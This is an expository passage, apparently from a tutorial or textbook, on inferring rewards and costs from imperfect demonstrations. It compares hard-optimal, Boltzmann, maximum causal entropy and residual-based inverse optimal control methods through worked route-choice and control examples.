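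But the indicator reward does not explain the behaviour, because it only restates the policy as a reward. The analyst could construct one just as easily for a driver who goes round in circles. Each slip earns the same reward as a deliberate action, and the data provide no information about states the demonstrator did not visit. The indicator reward also fails in a new environment, for the same reason as the advantage function.

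The noisy route data require a small change because the driver takes two different routes from the same state. A reward of 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D makes both observed routes optimal. The data then have a likelihood of 1 in 1,024, which is 1,024 times the likelihood under zero weights. An informative reward therefore exists for these ten trips, but it is outside the class the analyst chose.

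Adding a feature is a less drastic way to enlarge the class. Suppose that C passes a bakery and the other routes do not. With weights of 1 per mile, 0 per turn and −4 per bakery, A and C both have a cost of 2, while B and D have a cost of 8. With three features, C is no longer inside the hull. The new feature corrects an omission if the driver had an errand at the bakery, but it treats a mistake as a preference if the driver missed a junction. We cannot tell from the ten trips which is right, and with enough features an analyst could explain any odd trip in this way.

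### More data can leave less information

Even unrestricted rewards stop helping once the demonstrator has made enough different mistakes. Because the demonstrator took each mistaken action, the analyst must set its loss $g(s,a)$ to zero and treat it as being as good as the best action in that state.

The earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions has 30 possible mistakes, three in each state. Each new mistake removes a dimension from the feasible set, and once all 30 have occurred, only trivial rewards remain.

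A 1 percent slip rate can produce this result quickly. Suppose slips are spread evenly over the three wrong actions and the demonstrator visits all states equally often. On each visit to a state, the demonstrator then makes a given mistake with probability 1/300. Fifty trajectories of 100 steps contain, on average, about 24 of the 30 possible mistakes. After about 190 trajectories, there is a 95 percent chance that all 30 have appeared.

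The demonstrator's first mistake rules out the true reward, so more data does not bring the estimate closer to the truth, as it usually would. Further observation eliminates the remaining informative rewards one dimension at a time. If the demonstrator keeps returning to every state and takes each action there with some positive probability, unlimited data leave only trivial rewards, and less frequent mistakes only delay this outcome.

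The result is less extreme if the demonstrator never takes certain actions, even by accident. A tired driver may miss a junction but will not drive into the river. The analyst can then still assign a positive loss to driving into the river, so the feasible set retains informative rewards. These rewards distinguish what the driver sometimes does from what the driver never does, but they treat the usual route and the missed junction as equally good.

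Slips can also provide information about states that an exactly optimal demonstrator would avoid. A driver who misses a junction has to recover, and the recovery shows what the driver considers best in an unfamiliar place. The hard-optimal model gives the trajectory probability zero because of the missed junction, so the analyst cannot use the good decisions that followed.

### When the control is a continuous quantity

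A careful driver choosing among four routes could produce a flawless record, but almost no real record is flawless when the control is a continuous quantity, such as a force or a steering angle. For example, the machine from Kalman's problem has dynamics $dx/dt=x+u$ and cost $qx^2+ru^2$, and an optimal controller applies exactly $u=-Kx$. If the system has no randomness, the hard-optimal model puts all its probability on one path from each starting point, so a recording that differs from that path in the fifth decimal place has probability zero.

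Suppose the analyst measures a control of −3.1 at $x=1$ and −5.8 at $x=2$. These values imply gains of 3.1 and 2.9. The formula $q/r=K^2-2K$ then gives ratios of 3.41 and 2.61, so no cost in the class fits both measurements. A cost of zero would fit any measurements, but the requirement $r>0$ excludes it. The controller may be optimal with a gain of 3, and the discrepancy may come from the sensor.

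In practice, the analyst would fit a single gain that comes close to all the measurements. This already drops the assumption of exact optimality, because it allows the recorded controls to differ from the optimal ones. The approach may still fail. If the true gain is 2.1 and the fitted gain is 1.9, no admissible cost makes the fitted controller optimal.

Human movement varies far more than this. In *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart studied hand movements in 120 depth-camera videos of everyday activities such as making cereal and taking medicine. They described the hand at each moment by nine numbers: its position, velocity and acceleration along three axes. People can reach for a box in many reasonable ways, and no two recordings are likely to agree in all nine numbers at every moment. Monfort and colleagues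 therefore modelled the control at each moment as a Gaussian distribution around a central value, so that nearby movements also have positive probability density.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the consequences of noisy control on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering, which produced five imperfect 100-step trajectories. They then inferred one cost function with maximum margin planning and another with their own maximum causal entropy method, computed the optimal controller for each, and evaluated both controllers under the true cost. The maximum margin controller performed poorly. They say this is because no cost function has an optimal trajectory whose features match those of the demonstrations. The controller from their own method did better than the demonstrations.

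The experiment shows that the problem can damage a controller as well as an inferred reward, and that slack variables do not solve it. Slack variables guarantee that maximum margin planning returns some cost function, but the optimal behaviour under that function may still differ greatly from the demonstrator's. The experiment used only five trajectories with artificial noise in one simulator, so it is limited evidence of how often the problem damages a controller. In an abstract on their maximum entropy method, Ziebart and colleagues also warned that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no policy is much better than all the others, which they said can happen often in noisy data.

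### Hidden reasons instead of mistakes

Economists faced the same difficulty when they began to estimate people's objectives from sequences of decisions. Rust (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, used the example of Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided which buses should have their engines replaced with rebuilt ones. The data recorded his decisions and each bus's mileage. Rust wanted to test whether Zurcher was minimising the expected discounted cost of running the fleet, and to predict what he would do if engines became more expensive.

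Suppose only mileage mattered to the decision, and Zurcher replaced one bus's engine at 150,000 miles but kept another's at the same mileage. If he acted optimally, he must have been indifferent at 150,000 miles. When running costs rise with mileage, he can be indifferent at only one mileage, because the value of keeping the engine falls as its mileage rises, while the value of replacing it stays the same. A similar pair of decisions at 200,000 miles would therefore give every cost function of this kind probability zero. Rust could not have usefully tested his hypothesis, because two ordinary inconsistencies would have been enough to reject it.

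Rawat and Rust call this problem "statistical degeneracy". The optimal policy takes a single action in each state, but people in the same observed state usually make different choices, which the model cannot explain. Their description covers differences between people, such as the three drivers' different tastes, as well as inconsistency in one person.

Rust's solution was to assume that the decision-maker knows something the statistician does not. Zurcher might have heard a strange noise from one engine, or had a mechanic free that week. Rust represented this information by adding an unobserved amount to the utility of each option. Zurcher still never makes a mistake, and his decision is an exact function of everything he knows, but it looks random to the statistician, who sees only the mileage.

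The unobserved amounts also affect Zurcher's planning, because he knows he will learn new things about his buses in future months and an optimal plan takes this into account. Rust therefore included these amounts in Bellman's equation instead of adding random errors to a finished decision rule. He called the result "an internally consistent statistical model", in which the same assumptions determine both the agent's plan and the probabilities of the data.

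The same idea can explain the trip by C. With weights of (1, 0), the cost of C is 4 higher than that of A. C was still the best choice if an errand near it was worth more than four miles of driving to the driver that morning. The trip has positive probability only if the distribution of unobserved amounts allows values this large. Rust notes that the usual distributions have no upper or lower limit, so every route has positive probability under any weights, and no single trip can rule out an informative reward.

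To keep this solution's calculation manageable, Rust assumed that the unobserved amounts in successive periods are connected only through the observed state. A chronic engine fault that does not show up in the mileage would violate this assumption, because it would affect Zurcher's decisions about the same bus month after month. A weekly errand near C would also violate it in the driver's data.

Machine-learning researchers introduced randomness differently. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, required the model to match certain measures of the demonstrated behaviour and otherwise to be as uncertain as possible. Both approaches include the hard-optimal model as a limiting case. Rawat and Rust show that as the scale of the hidden amounts shrinks to zero, the probability of the best action goes to 1 and that of every other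 action goes to 0. In the maximum causal entropy model, the corresponding step is to replace a smoothed maximum with an ordinary one. Ziebart and colleagues note that this turns their algorithm into value iteration, a standard method for computing an optimal policy.

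## Models that give every trajectory some probability

A noise model assumes that the demonstrator takes better options more often but might take any of them. A mistake then makes the true reward less probable without ruling it out. The models below all apply an exponential function, but to different quantities: the value of a single action, the reward of a whole path, or an action value that accounts for later randomness.

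### Choosing each action by its value

The simplest model keeps optimal planning and softens only the choice. The analyst computes the optimal action values $Q^*$ for a candidate reward and assumes that

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/T\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(Q^*(s,b)/T\big)}.$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the demonstrator takes it about 2.7 times as often at $T=1$ and about 22,000 times as often at $T=0.1$. Researchers call this a Boltzmann model, after the distribution of the same form in physics.

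In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) multiply these probabilities over all observed actions to get a likelihood, and combine it with a prior over rewards. They write $\alpha$ for $1/T$ and interpret it as the analyst's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

The denominator depends on the reward, but their formula for the posterior treats it as a constant. The numerators alone favour any weights that give the observed trips a high reward. For the noisy trips in the route example, if both weights must lie between −1 and 1, the numerators are largest at (−1, −1), which describes a driver who loves miles and turns and should always take D. Letting the denominator vary with the reward prevents this, because the observed trips are then compared with the alternatives.

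The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps on a grid of rewards and accepts or rejects each step by comparing posterior probabilities. To save time, it keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when a step makes some other action better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler whose steps take much less computation. This sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and also works in continuous spaces.

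An analyst who needs one reward can take the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error. Planning with this mean also minimises the expected loss in value, as does planning with the average of the feasible set. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two imperfect demonstrators, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered rewards closer to the true one and produced better policies than Ng and Russell's.

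Economists derived the same exponential formula from hidden reasons instead of mistakes. Rawat and Rust trace it to McFadden's work on single choices in 1973, which Rust extended to sequences of decisions in 1987. Suppose the decision-maker picks the action with the largest total $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where the statistician cannot see $\varepsilon(a)$. If each $\varepsilon(a)$ independently follows a Gumbel distribution with scale $\sigma$, the probability that no total exceeds $x$ is, apart from a constant shift in $x$,

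$$\prod_b\exp\big(-e^{(Q(s,b)-x)/\sigma}\big)=\exp\Big(-e^{-x/\sigma}\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\sigma}\Big).$$

The expected largest total is $\sigma\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\sigma}$, which replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation. Each action's share of the sum inside the logarithm is the probability that its total is the largest.

The two versions of $Q$ therefore differ. Rust's includes the hidden amounts that the decision-maker expects in future periods. In Ramachandran and Amir's, the expert values each action as if every later choice will be optimal, even though the expert may choose badly now. The two versions agree in the route example because it has only one decision.

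### The least committed distribution over paths

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths. They started from feature matching, which many different mixtures can satisfy. To choose among them, they applied the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy the known constraints. Entropy is the average of $-\log P$, and is high when a distribution spreads its probability widely.

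The noisy trips average 2.4 miles and 7.8 turns. All three of these distributions match both averages:

| A | B | C | D | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28/30 | 1/30 | 0 | 1/30 | 0.42 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 1/10 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 64/70 | 1/70 | 4/70 | 1/70 | 0.53 |

No distribution with these averages has higher entropy than the last. To find it, we maximise $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ over paths $\tau$, subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and the expected feature counts equal the observed averages $\tilde f$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the first constraint and $-w$ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

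$$-\log P(\tau)-1+\lambda-w\cdot f_\tau=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau)=\frac{e^{-w\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(w)},\quad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{-w\cdot f_{\tau'}}.$$

The weights $w$ on miles and turns first appear in the solution, as the multipliers that enforce the match. The cost of a path is $w\cdot f_\tau$. Paths with equal costs have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7.

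The same weights maximise the likelihood of the data. The average log-likelihood per trip is $-w\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(w)$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$-\tilde f+\sum_\tau P(\tau)f_\tau .$$

The gradient is expected minus observed feature counts for a cost, and observed minus expected for a reward, because the reward's weights have the opposite sign. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the two sets of counts agree and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies to the fitted model.

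### Fitting the noisy trips

For the noisy data, the solution is $w=(\ln 2,0)$, or about (0.69, 0). Each extra mile halves a route's probability, and turns make no difference. Route C is four miles longer than A and so 1/16 as likely, while B and D are six miles longer and 1/64 as likely. The probabilities of A, B, C and D are in the ratio 64 : 1 : 4 : 1, which gives averages of $168/70=2.4$ miles and $546/70=7.8$ turns, as required.

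Zero weights are no longer a free solution, because they now make a definite and poor prediction, that the driver takes each route a quarter of the time. Under zero weights, the ten trips have a likelihood of $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million. Under the fitted weights it is

$$\Big(\frac{64}{70}\Big)^9\times\frac{4}{70}\approx 0.026,$$

which is about 27,000 times higher. The gradient shows why a search that starts at zero moves away. Uniform choice averages 6 miles and 6 turns, so the expected mileage is too high by 3.6, and raising the weight on miles improves the fit.

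A Bayesian analyst can now take the trip by C into account without ruling out the fitted weights. Suppose the only candidates are zero weights, with a prior probability of 1 percent, and the fitted weights, with 99 percent. Nine trips by A multiply the odds in favour of the fitted weights by about 117,000, and the trip by C divides them by about 4.4. Under the hard-optimal model, the same trip by C eliminated every informative reward.

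Zero weights remain the best fit when the observed averages equal those of uniform choice, as they do for a driver who takes C every day. The cost of C is always the average of the other three costs, so its probability is the geometric mean of their probabilities and cannot exceed 1/4. The model thus gives C a positive probability under any weights but cannot represent a preference for it.

The fit also predicts that if A closes, the driver will take C two times in three, and B and D one time in six each. However, the evidence for this prediction is a single trip.

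### When the demonstrator is perfect

For the clean data, in which all ten trips take route A, no finite weights maximise the likelihood. With weights $(c,0)$, the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-4c}+2e^{-6c})$, which rises towards 1 as $c$ grows but never reaches it. The gradient is never zero, because the data average exactly 2 miles and a model that gives every route some probability must average more.

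The likelihood approaches 1 along every direction strictly inside the wedge of weights that make A optimal, whether the driver dislikes turns, enjoys them or ignores them, so the original ambiguity returns.

The same difficulty can arise when the demonstrator makes a mistake. Finite weights exist only if the observed averages lie strictly inside the triangle with corners A, B and D. A trip by C moves the average inside, but a single trip by B or D leaves it on an edge. The last column of this table adds a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight, and gives the most probable weights:

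| Ten trips | Without a prior | With the Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by A | Infinite, in any direction inside the wedge | (0.89, −0.33) |
| 9 by A, 1 by C | (0.69, 0) | (0.62, −0.08) |
| 9 by A, 1 by B | Infinite, towards the direction (1, 1) | (0.92, 0.50) |
| 9 by A, 1 by D | Infinite, towards the direction (0, −1) | (0.40, −0.79) |

Without a prior, an odd trip by B or D pushes the weights in the same directions as in the hard-optimal model. The prior keeps the weights finite, but one odd trip still determines whether the driver seems to like or dislike turns.

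For a perfect demonstrator, the sign of the second weight also depends on the prior. A Laplacian prior, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, gives (1.00, 0) at scale 1 for the clean data, while the estimate under the Gaussian prior suggests that the demonstrator likes turns. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for problems where most states have negligible rewards, and a prior that favours extreme values for problems with a few goals. They also state that, for an optimal expert whose whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.

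The Laplacian penalty is equivalent to relaxing the requirement that the features match exactly. Here it allows each average to differ by up to 0.1, and the fitted model averages 2.1 miles and 7.95 turns. This tolerance is reasonable because ten trips give only an estimate of a driver's long-run averages.

### Forks in the road

On a longer journey, applying the exponential to actions gives different probabilities from applying it to paths. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two places. One leaves the starting point by its own road, and the other two share a road before they fork. Under the action model, the driver takes each road with probability 1/2, then each branch of the shared road with probability 1/2, so the separate route has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. Under the path model, each route has probability 1/3. The action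 model's probabilities also change on the return trip, because the driver meets the forks in a different order.

This can make the worst route the most probable. If the separate route has a reward 0.5 lower than the others, the action model at temperature 1 gives it 38 percent and the others 31 percent each. The path model gives it 23 percent and the others 38 percent each. Researchers who label sequences of words call this problem label bias. The action model divides probability among the options at each decision separately, so paths with many forks lose probability.

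The path model also has an odd consequence, because adding a fork to the shared road raises the probability that the driver takes it from one half to two thirds, even though no route has improved. Which prediction is better depends on whether drivers compare complete routes in advance or decide at each junction, and we can't determine that mathematically.

The path and action models differ more clearly in computation. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that a search for the most likely weights can get stuck at a local maximum under the action model but not under the path model. A path's reward is linear in the weights, and subtracting $\log Z$ gives a concave function, so any local maximum is also a global one. The action model replaces the linear reward with an optimal action value, which is the largest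 of many linear functions, and the result is no longer concave.

### Adding up all the paths

A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate $Z$ backwards from the destination. When actions have certain outcomes, let $Z(s)$ be the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from $s$ to the destination. It equals 1 at the destination, and elsewhere

$$Z(s)=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}Z(s'),$$

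where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Each action's share of this sum is its probability. A second pass runs forwards from the starting point and uses these probabilities to find how often the driver is expected to use each road segment. Multiplying by the segments' features gives the expected feature counts for the gradient.

The sum of path weights can be infinite in a network with loops, even if every action has a negative reward. For example, if the number of unfinished paths doubles at every step and each step has a reward of −0.5, the weight of each path is multiplied by 0.61 per step, but the total weight is multiplied by 1.21. The calculation also requires known transitions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that when they are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them or rely on sampling.

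For continuous controls such as forces, exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, consider only paths near the demonstration and approximate their distribution by a Gaussian. Let $g$ and $H$ be the first and second derivatives of the total reward with respect to the controls. The approximate log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

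$$\tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|.$$

The first term is highest when the demonstration is at a peak of the reward, and the second is higher for steeper peaks. Shrinking the reward towards zero flattens the peak and drives the likelihood to zero, so the zero reward is a particularly bad explanation here. The demonstration only has to be better than nearby trajectories. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route.

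### Random outcomes and causal entropy

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues extended the path model to actions with random outcomes, using an approximation that multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions. They assumed that the randomness had only a limited effect on behaviour.

Suppose a motorway takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 60 on the others, while a back road always takes 30. The driver cannot know the traffic in advance, and each minute lowers the reward by 0.1. The motorway is 10 minutes slower on average, but the approximation gives it a probability of 58 percent. The quick trips account for 98 percent of the motorway's total because their exponentiated rewards are much larger than those of the slow trips, so the formula in effect describes a driver who can partly choose the traffic.

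In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy. This adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions so far, so later outcomes cannot influence earlier choices. They maximised it subject to matched feature counts and known transition probabilities. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the solution satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

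These are the soft Bellman equations. The analyst sets $V$ to zero after the last step and works backwards. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, and with $k$ actions it exceeds the maximum by at most $\log k$. The equations average over outcomes before taking the exponential, so the motorway has a value of −4 and the back road −3. The driver then takes the motorway 27 percent of the time.

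With a temperature of 1, these equations are the same as those Rust derived from Gumbel-distributed hidden amounts. Rawat and Rust stress that the interpretations differ. Rust's agent never makes a mistake, whereas the machine-learning agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness itself. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people would want such a bonus.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the gradient from the recursion. For a reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives

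$$\nabla V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[\phi(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\nabla V(s')\Big].$$

This equation adds the features of the present step to the expected features of all later steps, so $\nabla V(s_0)$ gives the expected feature counts from the starting state. If transitions are deterministic, the logarithms of the action probabilities along a trajectory sum to its total reward minus $V(s_0)$. The gradient of this sum is therefore the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, as in the path model.

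If transitions are random, the sum also includes the difference between the expected and the actual value of each next state. These differences average out with unlimited data but not in a finite sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, because of them, maximising the likelihood of the actions may no longer be a convex problem. Matching feature counts is still convex and therefore easier, but the two methods can now give different weights.

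Ziebart and colleagues prove that maximum causal entropy also minimises the worst-case log-loss over all behaviours with the observed feature counts. Log-loss is the average of $-\log P$ for what actually happens. In the route example, $-\log P$ equals a route's cost plus a constant. Every mixture of routes that averages 2.4 miles and 7.8 turns therefore has the same expected log-loss, 0.53 bits, whether the driver's unusual trips are all by C or split between B and D. Another prediction could do better for one of these drivers only by doing worse for another driver with the same averages.

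### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The best-known early test of the path model used real drivers. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks, which gave more than 100,000 miles of satellite-positioning data and about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent of the trips as too short, too roundabout or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. Each model received a trip's start and destination and predicted the route:

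| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | None |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | None |
| Action model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | None |
| Path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning predicts a route but no probabilities. The path model was best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. On the distance measure, it beat the optimal route under the action model's weights by only about one percentage point. The difference in log probability is more substantial. If the logarithms are natural, the path model made a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable as the action model did. It is unclear which trips this measure covers, because the paper's text refers to the training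 set but the caption of its results refers to withheld trips.

The filtering may have removed some of the drivers' worst mistakes, so we can learn less from the study about imperfect demonstrators. The study also tested the model's predictions but not its weights, because nobody knew the drivers' true preferences. In the 2009 paper, Ziebart and colleagues report that adding information about time of day, accidents, construction and congestion raised the matched distance to 82.6 percent. Some of the apparent noise was therefore a sensible response to conditions that the first model left out.

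They also applied the approach to diaries from 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. Describing one person's day took 118.3 bits on average, compared with 122.6 for a simple model in which the next activity depends only on the current one. They call these results preliminary.

### Why the helicopter controller improved on its demonstrations

In the helicopter experiment described earlier, the controller that Ziebart and colleagues obtained with maximum causal entropy did better than its noisy demonstrations.

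The form of the problem explains the improvement. The simulator had linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, the cost was quadratic, and the features were the squares and products of the state and control variables. A model that matches the demonstrations on these features has the same expected cost as they do under any quadratic cost, including the unknown true one. The fitted policy is a Gaussian distribution around the control that is optimal for the learned cost. Removing the random part leaves the average path unchanged and reduces the variation around it, which cannot raise a cost that penalises deviations. The final controller is therefore at least as good as the demonstrations if the match is exact.

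This is strong evidence that the method can handle the kind of noise it assumes. But all the mistakes were random, so the experiment does not show how the method handles a pilot who keeps making the same mistake. This study and the taxi study are now mainly of historical interest, since Google Maps has used inverse reinforcement learning on a far larger scale.

### How quickly the estimates improve

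In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that for causal entropy models with rewards linear in known features, the squared error in the reward weights shrinks like $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrated trajectories, and so does the excess prediction error. The error in the weights counts more in directions that affect behaviour more. Earlier guarantees had errors that shrank like $1/\sqrt n$. If the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, no method can improve on the $1/n$ rate for the weights. The theorem also covers demonstrators who do not follow the model, but the weights then approach the best available approximation.

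Suppose the driver follows the path model with weights $(\ln 2,0)$. After 100 trips, the usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 0.12 for the weight on miles and 0.20 for the weight on turns. After 1,000 trips, they fall to 0.04 and 0.06. Ten trips are too few for this formula, because in about 54 percent of ten-trip records the observed averages would lie on the edge of the triangle, and without a prior the estimated weights would be infinite. The theorem avoids this by limiting the size of the weights and requiring a minimum number of trajectories.

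The standard error also depends strongly on how random the demonstrator is, which the rate does not show. If both weights double, to $(2\ln 2,0)$, the driver takes A more than 99 percent of the time. The analyst then needs nearly 60 times as many trips to estimate the weight on turns with the same standard error, because the informative trips by other routes become rare.

With random transitions, it is still unknown whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible accuracy. Maximum likelihood might achieve it, but its objective is not convex. Feature matching is tractable but may need more data.

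*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the reward is linear in known features. Its method estimates the policy from one long record of behaviour, then computes a reward from the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities. Rewards that differ by shaping fit equally well, so the method chooses the one whose square is smallest on average.

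For a simple class of policies that contains the true one, the squared error in this reward shrinks roughly like $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observed steps. If the analyst knows only that the action values vary smoothly with the state, the error shrinks much more slowly. At the lowest whole-number level of smoothness, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data with two state variables and about 64 times as much with ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

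Their upper bounds require every action to have at least some fixed positive probability in every state, and they weaken as this minimum approaches zero. An optimal demonstrator who always takes the single best action does not satisfy this condition, because the other actions have probability zero. The logarithms of those probabilities, which should supply the actions' rewards, are then infinite.

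## Allowing a bounded error without a probability model

A noise model allows for mistakes, but the analyst has to specify how often mistakes of each size occur. Other methods avoid this by measuring how far the behaviour is from optimal, then either minimising that distance or setting a limit on it. The analyst still has to make other choices, such as the scale of the reward or the size of the limit.

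### Minimising the violation of the optimality conditions

At the optimum of a smooth optimisation problem, certain equations hold. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, measure how badly the observed decisions violate these equations, and look for the objective with the smallest total violation. Suppose someone chooses $x$ to minimise $\sum_j\alpha_jf_j(x)$ subject to constraints $g_i(x)\le 0$. The analyst knows the functions and wants the weights $\alpha_j$. Each observed choice has two kinds of residual:

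$$e_{\text{stat}}=\sum_j\alpha_j\nabla f_j(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(x),\qquad e_{\text{comp},i}=\lambda_i\,g_i(x).$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ measures how strongly constraint $i$ restricts the choice. If the problem is convex and $x$ satisfies the constraints, then $x$ is optimal exactly when some multipliers make every residual zero. The method chooses the weights and multipliers that minimise a penalty on the residuals, such as their sum of squares, over all observations. The residuals are linear in the unknowns, so this minimisation is also convex and a solver can find the global minimum.

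But setting all the weights and multipliers to zero makes every residual zero, whatever the person did. Keshavarz and colleagues therefore fix one weight at 1, ideally the weight on a part of the objective that the analyst already knows. In their consumer example, a shopper minimises the price paid, which has a weight of 1, minus an unknown utility. They simulated 200 purchases of five products and fitted a quadratic utility, although the true one was not quadratic. The relative error on new data was 6 percent.

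Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, extended the idea to whole trajectories. For a system $\dot x=f(x,u)$ with running cost $c\cdot\phi(x,u)$, the optimality conditions are

$$\dot p=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial u}=0,\qquad\text{where } H=c\cdot\phi+p\cdot f.$$

The costate $p(t)$ is the rate at which the remaining cost changes with the state. As before, the residuals are linear in the unknowns $c$, $p$ and $\dot p$, zero weights fit perfectly, and the remedy is to fix one weight.

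This method does not need to compute the optimal behaviour for each candidate cost. On linear systems with quadratic costs it took 4 seconds, while three earlier methods, including feature matching and maximum margin planning, took between 68 and 280 seconds. Its error in the weights was below one ten-millionth, compared with 0.07 to 0.70 for the others. But these trials used perfect recordings of optimal behaviour and the correct features. When Johnson and colleagues added unknown terms to the true cost, their method kept its advantage only when the additions were small. The conditions can also hold at a local optimum, so outside convex problems a residual of zero does not prove that the behaviour is optimal.

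We can't take derivatives over routes, but we can measure the violation directly as each trip's extra cost over the best route. We put weight $w$ on miles and $1-w$ on turns, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The costs are then $8-6w$ for A, $2+6w$ for B, 6 for C and 8 for D. Route A is optimal if $w$ is between 1/2 and 1.

In the noisy data, only the trip by C has an extra cost for these values of $w$. It equals $6w-2$, which is smallest at $w=1/2$. Below 1/2, the nine trips by A also have an extra cost, and the total is larger. The inferred preference is therefore that the driver dislikes a turn exactly as much as a mile, because $w=1/2$ minimizes the extra cost of the trip by C without adding any to the trips by A. Adding a thousand more trips by A would not change this result.

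### Noisy recordings bias the weights

Minimising the violation can give the wrong weights even with unlimited data. Suppose a machine is 2 units from its target and a control $u$ moves it to $2+u$. The cost is $q(2+u)^2+ru^2$, so the optimal control satisfies $q(2+u)+ru=0$. If $q=r=1$, the optimal control is −1. The demonstrator's controls average −1 but vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With unlimited recordings, least squares on this equation gives:

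| Normalisation | Estimate of $q/r$ (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| $r=1$ | 0.6 |
| $q=1$ | 1.67 |
| $q+r=1$ | 1 |

When $r=1$, the residual is $2q+(q+1)u$. The noise in $u$ is multiplied by $q+1$, so least squares lowers $q$ partly because a smaller $q$ reduces the noise. Fixing $q$ instead of $r$ produces the opposite bias. If the weights sum to 1, the noise always has a coefficient of 1 and the bias disappears, but only because the example is simple.

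*Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) gives the general reason for the bias. Residual methods minimise the suboptimality of the measured data, but measurement noise makes the data look suboptimal.

Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, because the noise affects the quantities that multiply the unknown weights. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, correct for it by estimating the optimal controls and the weights together. If $U_d$ is the $d$th recorded control sequence, they solve

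$$\min_{U,\beta}\ \sum_d (U-U_d)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(U-U_d)\qquad\text{subject to } U \text{ being optimal under } \beta.$$

Here $\beta$ contains the weights and multipliers, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, which Rickenbach and colleagues re-estimate as the calculation proceeds. The recordings may deviate from the optimum, but the estimated sequence $U$ must satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. In the machine example, $U$ is the average control, −1, so $q/r$ is 1. This version requires no particular noise distribution. They also offer a Bayesian version for when the analyst knows the distribution.

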